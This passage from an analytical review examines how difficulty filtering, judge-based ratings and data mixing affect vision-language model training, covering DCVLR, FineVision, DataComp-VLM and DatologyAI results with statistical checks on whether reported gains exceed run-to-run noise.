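Training on the best subset raised the score 10.7 points above the untrained model's. Training on a random subset from the same source raised it 9.1 points, so the difficulty filter added only 1.6. Random subsets also scored higher on average than the team's own entry, so the entry's high score isn't evidence that its selection worked.

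Some of the 9.1-point gain might have come from training on any reasonable source, rather than from choosing Walton. Applying the same filter to Open-R1, another of the organizers' datasets, gave 46.4%, only 2.7 points below filtered Walton. That gap is still larger than the gain from filtering within Walton, but a random subset of Open-R1 would be needed to separate the effects of source and filter properly.

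Training on the hardest examples did no better than training on random ones. Shin and colleagues suggest that examples the model nearly always fails can be unstable to train on or poorly matched to the recipe. Some may also have wrong reference answers, in which case a model that answers correctly 16 times still gets $k = 0$.

### Telling a gain from noise

The repeated runs make it possible to check whether 1.6 points is more than chance. A standard deviation describes how much single runs vary, while the average of several runs is more stable. If the two averages come from $n_1$ and $n_2$ runs with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, the standard error of their difference is

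$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1^2}{n_1} + \frac{s_2^2}{n_2}} = \sqrt{\frac{1.0^2}{5} + \frac{0.2^2}{3}} \approx 0.46$$

The difference is about 3.5 standard errors. Allowing for the small number of runs, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.4 to 2.8 points. The filter probably helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

Even this calculation may be too optimistic, because it relies on a standard deviation of 0.2 from only three runs. Such an estimate can easily be several times too low, and the other two filtered subsets have standard deviations above 2. If the true standard deviation were 1.0, as for the random subsets, the standard error would be 0.73 and the difference would be only 2.2 standard errors, which is borderline with eight runs in total.

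The evidence for the exact threshold is weaker still. The subset with $k \le 8$ beat the one with $k \le 3$ by 1.9 points, but with a standard error of 1.3. The comparison also used the challenge's own tests, which slightly favours whichever threshold came out best.

Many papers on selection report only one run per subset. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 point across runs, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.4, and a lead of up to 2.8 points could be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of $d$ points, each subset needs roughly $16s^2/d^2$ runs, where $s$ is the standard deviation across runs. With $s = 1$, each subset needs four runs for a 2-point difference, 16 for a 1-point difference and 64 for half a point.

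These numbers don't transfer to other studies, because the noise depends on the model, the data and the tests. The repeated DICS runs varied far less, so much smaller leads were meaningful there. A group that can't repeat every run can repeat the random baseline a few times and use its spread as a guide. That spread can understate the noise in other subsets, though. In the table above, two of the three filtered subsets varied more than twice as much as the random ones.

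### Gains on one test and losses on others

DCVLR weights each test by its number of questions. LiveXivTQA and OlympiadBench, which has competition problems, together supply 83% of them.

| Test | Share of questions | Untrained | Random 1,000 | $k \le 8$ | Submitted entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveXivTQA | 47.6% | 56.8 | 77.9 | 78.8 | 74.5 |
| OlympiadBench | 35.6% | 13.4 | 11.2 | 14.4 | 11.7 |
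| Six physics tests | 7.8% | 9.5 | 9.1 | 9.8 | 9.5 |
| VMCBench | 6.0% | 79.8 | 78.7 | 79.0 | 78.2 |
| Omni3DBench | 3.0% | 34.8 | 34.1 | 34.1 | 32.6 |
| **Overall** | 100% | 38.4 | 47.5 | 49.1 | 46.0 |

Random examples from Walton raised only the LiveXivTQA score and slightly lowered all the others. The submitted entry did worse than the untrained model on six of the ten tests. If every test had the same weight, the entry's gain would be 1.3 points instead of 7.6, and without LiveXivTQA the average would fall by half a point.

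By contrast, about 1.1 of the filter's 1.6 points come from OlympiadBench and only 0.4 from LiveXivTQA. On OlympiadBench, random examples lowered the model's score by 2.2 points and filtered ones raised it by 1.0, so the filter mostly prevented damage to a skill the model already had. This 3.2-point difference is the best evidence for the filter, because it is about five standard errors even if the filtered runs vary as much as the random ones.

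Neither subset improved scores much on Omni3DBench or the physics tests, which the organizers kept secret until the final evaluation. The filtered subset changed those scores by less than a point. LiveXivTQA, by contrast, was public during the challenge, and the team had chosen its data source to resemble that test.

### More data, other filters and other models

Training on more random examples from Walton didn't raise the average.

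| Random examples | Runs | Overall score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 4 | 47.0% | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 47.5% | 0.8 |
| 5,000 | 4 | 47.2% | 0.4 |
| 7,500 | 3 | 46.9% | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 46.7% | – |

(The paper gives the standard deviation for 1,000 examples as 0.8 here and 1.0 in the comparison of thresholds.)

The model gained 8.6 points from only 250 examples. That is too few to teach much new knowledge, so they may mostly teach the model how to use what it already knows on questions like those in LiveXivTQA. Results varied less with larger subsets. With 250 examples, nearly all of the variation came from LiveXivTQA, where the standard deviation was 4.4 points.

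The model trained for the same number of steps on every subset, so it saw each example 40 times as often with the 250-example subset as with the 10,000-example one. This rules out a common explanation for good results from small subsets, that they involve less training. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 examples might still do better with longer training or another learning rate.

They also tried to make the subsets more varied by balancing clusters or subject categories and by leaving out some topics. Several versions beat random selection, but none beat the difficulty filter, and combining them with the filter didn't help. On Open-R1, the filter alone gave 46.4%, excluding geometry, biology and statistics gave 45.3%, and doing both gave 44.4%. Adding examples from CoSyn, a synthetic dataset, also lowered the score, even after GPT-4o rewrote the answers as step-by-step solutions.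 Many of these tests were run only once, so they are weak evidence against variety in general.

The difficulty scores came from Qwen2.5-VL, and they helped some other models more than others.

| Model trained | Random 1,000 | $k \le 8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B | 18.2% | 23.3% |
| Phi-4 | 31.4% | 32.7% |
| Gemma3-4B | 31.6% | 30.7% |

Only Molmo's 5.1-point gain is clearly larger than the noise seen with Qwen. The changes for Phi-4 and Gemma3 are small enough that another run could reverse them. Phi-4 reached 33.1% with its own difficulty scores, about the same as with Qwen's, so the source of the scores may not matter much for Phi-4.

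Scoring all of Walton took about 200 GPU-hours. That is a lot of compute for a 1.6-point gain if a team needs only one small training set, although later projects can reuse the scores.

Because DCVLR starts from an instruction-tuned model, it measures what data adds to a model that has already had extensive training. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) describes a benchmark that also fixes the recipe but includes models from before that stage, such as LLaVA-1.5 without visual instruction tuning. One of its pools consists of web links to 12.8 million image-text pairs, and the researchers could download only 68.5% of them because the other links no longer worked. Repeating such a study on the same data therefore requires a stored copy of the images.

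### FineVision: rating 24 million examples

Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues (2025), in *FineVision*, tested filters on a much larger pool. They combined more than 200 public sources into 24 million examples, with 89 million turns (a turn is one question and its answer). Two 32-billion-parameter models rated every turn from 1 to 5 on four properties:

- **formatting**, or how clean and readable the text is;
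- **relevance**, or how well the answer responds to the question;
- **visual dependency**, or how much the question needs an image;
- **image-question correspondence**, or how well the image supports answering the question.

The researchers then removed turns with low ratings and trained a model on the rest. They tried thresholds on each rating separately and on all four together. Filtering generally didn't improve the average score, and in the combined test the full dataset did best. They report these results in graphs rather than tables and conclude that keeping a broad dataset works better than filtering aggressively.

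One reason may be that none of the judges' prompts includes both the image and the answer. A turn that answers "What colour is the bus?" with "Blue" can get top marks on all four properties even if the photograph shows a red bus. The visual-dependency prompt contains only the question, so "What colour is the snow?" would probably score high because it asks about a colour, whereas VisNec would score it near zero.

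Some ratings also barely vary between turns. On formatting, 97.2% of turns scored 4 or 5, so a threshold of 4 removes less than 3% of the data. The two visual ratings vary more, but when one is high, the other tends to be low, so a filter that requires high values on both discards many turns that score well on one.

The filters could also change the balance of subjects. Mathematics scored low on all four properties, so a strict threshold removes more mathematics than photographs. About 35% of FineVision's examples have no image. If the researchers also applied the visual-dependency threshold to these examples, it would have removed much of the text-only data, whatever its quality.

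Wiedmann and colleagues rightly conclude only that these particular ratings are poor filters. Their experiments used a model with 460 million parameters, and larger models may respond differently. The training also goes beyond alignment, because it starts with a separate language model and image encoder. The combined model therefore has to learn from FineVision both to use images and to follow instructions.

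The researchers had already cleaned the "unfiltered" dataset by removing corrupted images, empty answers and repeated characters, and by merging some overlapping sources. Their result therefore gives little evidence about the effect of skipping those steps.

They also tested a filter that removes training images that closely resemble test images. It lowered the FineVision model's average by 1.6 points and the averages for three other datasets by 2.7 to 3.7. FineVision's lead over Cambrian-7M, the strongest of the other datasets, grew from 5.0 points to about 7.1. A study that judges filters only by the final score would reject this one, even though the lower scores are a better measure of how the models handle unfamiliar images.

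### Separating filtering from mixing

Filtering chooses examples within a source, while mixing decides how much to use from each source. If $p_d$ is the share of training devoted to source $d$, and $q_d(x)$ is the chance of drawing example $x$ once that source has been chosen, then the overall chance of drawing $x$ is

$$P(x) = p_d\,q_d(x)$$

Mixing changes $p_d$ and filtering changes $q_d$. *MaD-Mix* (2026) separates the two by treating quality filtering as an earlier step, then looking for the best weights for the filtered sources.

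In practice, filtering a whole pool changes both the quality of the examples and the mix of tasks. In an invented example, 60% of the pool is questions about photographs and 40% is mathematics problems. A judge's threshold keeps 80% of the photograph questions and 20% of the mathematics problems, so the filtered set is 86% photograph questions and 14% mathematics. If the trained model then does better on photographs and worse on mathematics, the cause may be the new mix rather than the quality of the examples.

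An additional control can separate these effects: a random subset with the same size and source mix as the filtered one, here 86% photographs and 14% mathematics. Comparing this control with an ordinary random subset measures the effect of changing the mix, and comparing the filtered subset with the control measures the effect of choosing better examples within each source.

*DataComp-VLM* (Farina, Udandarao and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for studying choices about training data. It contains 160 datasets, with 6 trillion tokens of captioned images, web documents with images, plain text and instruction data. Researchers can filter, mix, format or sample this data, then train models of one to eight billion parameters on 6.25 billion to 200 billion tokens.

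Farina and colleagues conclude from their experiments that "data mixing, not filtering, is key to a high-quality training dataset". Mixtures with a lot of instruction data improved more with scale than mixtures with a lot of captions. The largest model trained on their recommended mixture reached 63.6% on 33 tests, 5.4 points more than when trained on FineVision. However, the two datasets also draw on different sources, so mixing may not account for the whole difference.

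The lead was much narrower at a smaller scale. mlfoundations' *dcvlm-2b-model*, a two-billion-parameter model from the same project, trained on 25 billion tokens. Its mixture was 70% visual instruction data, 15% plain text, 10% captions and 5% documents with images. The comparison model had the same design and trained on the same number of tokens.

| Type of test | FineVision | DataComp-VLM mixture | Difference |
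|---|---|---|---|
| General understanding | 55.3 | 62.3 | +7.0 |
| Knowledge | 62.6 | 60.5 | −2.1 |
| Reading text and charts | 51.9 | 45.8 | −6.1 |
| Vision-centric | 45.8 | 47.3 | +1.5 |
| Multilingual | 40.6 | 44.2 | +3.6 |
| Text only | 46.3 | 47.8 | +1.5 |
| **Average over 33 tests** | 50.6 | 51.7 | +1.1 |

The new mixture is better for general understanding and clearly worse for reading text and charts. Someone who needs a model for scanned documents would do better with FineVision at this scale, despite its lower average score. mlfoundations describes the model as pretrained and says it shouldn't be expected to follow instructions reliably, so a mixture that suits this stage may not suit aligning a finished model with a few thousand examples.

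*DecoupleMix* (2026), another paper on mixing, similarly criticizes existing methods because they clean data without systematically assessing its difficulty and variety. It scores each dataset as a whole instead of single examples, which keeps the search manageable with hundreds of sources. But a whole-dataset score can't distinguish good examples from bad ones within a source.

### DatologyAI's 11.7 points

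*20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) reports a much larger benefit. Curation raised the average over 20 benchmarks by 11.7 points with the same architecture, recipe and compute. The result comes from DatologyAI, which sells data curation, so independent replication would be especially useful.

The baseline was the roughly ten million single-image examples in MAmmoTH-VL, a public instruction dataset. The curated version starts from the same examples but changes them in four ways:

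1. It removes duplicate images and text, which are common in MAmmoTH-VL because the dataset combines many overlapping sources.
2. It filters the remaining examples.
3. It changes the mix.
4. It adds synthetic data, some of it to cover more of the original material and some to teach particular skills.

Both versions contain the same total number of training tokens, so this is a fair test of the whole pipeline, but the 11.7 points don't measure the effect of filtering alone. The pipeline can also produce new examples for a skill that MAmmoTH-VL barely covers, which a selector that returns a subset of that pool can't do. Repeating the training after each of the four steps would show how much each one adds.

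A follow-up, *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), shows why individual measures need careful interpretation. It compares two models of the same size, one trained on DatologyAI's curated data and the other on the baseline data. The curated model made 1.98 false mentions per image description, compared with 2.45 for the baseline, but its descriptions were also much shorter, averaging 993 characters instead of 2,449. The paper attributes the reduction to the shorter length and doesn't claim that the model is more accurate per word.

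The paper also reports that the two models make errors at about the same rate per character. However, its printed averages imply about 2.0 false mentions per 1,000 characters for the curated model and 1.0 for the other. The averages for length and errors may come from different sets of images, which would explain the discrepancy. Either way, curation seems to have shortened the model's answers without lowering its error rate per character. Shorter answers can still be useful because they take less compute to generate.

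### What could reconcile the results

These studies seem to disagree about whether filtering works, but they tested different changes.

| Study | Change to the data | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Shin and colleagues | 1,000 harder examples instead of 1,000 random ones | +1.6 points |
| Wiedmann and colleagues | Turns with low judge ratings removed | Generally no gain |
| Farina and colleagues | Different sources and mixture | +5.4 points over FineVision |
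| DatologyAI | Duplicates removed, examples filtered, mix changed, synthetic data added | +11.7 points |

The two largest gains come from changes that do more than filter the data. If "curation" includes adding new data and changing the mix, it can matter a lot even when deleting examples does little.

How much a filter helps also depends on the quality of the pool. In a raw collection of web images, many captions have nothing to do with the picture, and a simple filter can remove them. A cleaned instruction dataset has few such errors left. Suppose 50% of the examples in one pool are useless and 5% in another. A perfect filter raises the share of useful examples from 50% to 100% in the first pool, but only from 95% to 100% in the second. A filter that makes mistakes could easily do more harm than good in the second pool.

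DICS beat the full pool of six million examples with a quarter of the data, while filtering by the FineVision ratings did not. This may be because DICS scores depend on both the image and the answer. But the DICS comparison had no random baseline, so the gain may not come from the filter.

Another explanation is repetition. When the amount of training is fixed, a model trains on each example in a smaller dataset more times, and later passes usually improve it less. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a pool has four equal parts, and one pass over an average part improves the model by 1 unit. The first pass over the best part improves it by 2 units, and the gain halves with each further pass.

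| Training budget, in parts | Best part only, repeated | New part each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 2 |
| 3 | 3.50 | 3 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 4 |

How strict a filter should be depends on how long the model will train, since a strict filter gives better results than a loose one on a small training budget but worse results on a large one. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, 2024), CLIP-type models trained on more than 450 million examples, counting repeats, did better with unfiltered web data than with LAION, a popular filtered dataset.

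The same effect could have contributed to the FineVision result. The standard training run covered the full dataset more than once, so any filtered version trained for the same number of steps would have repeated its examples more often. In the comparison with other datasets, FineVision was behind for the first few thousand steps and took the lead only after about one pass, so a shorter experiment would have favoured a different dataset.

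Repetition did little harm in DCVLR, where 250 examples worked almost as well as 10,000. The model used there had already learned to read images and answer questions, and most of its gain was on one type of question. A model that still has to learn to read charts, count objects and recognize landmarks needs examples of each, and a strict filter is more likely to remove examples of a skill it can't learn elsewhere.
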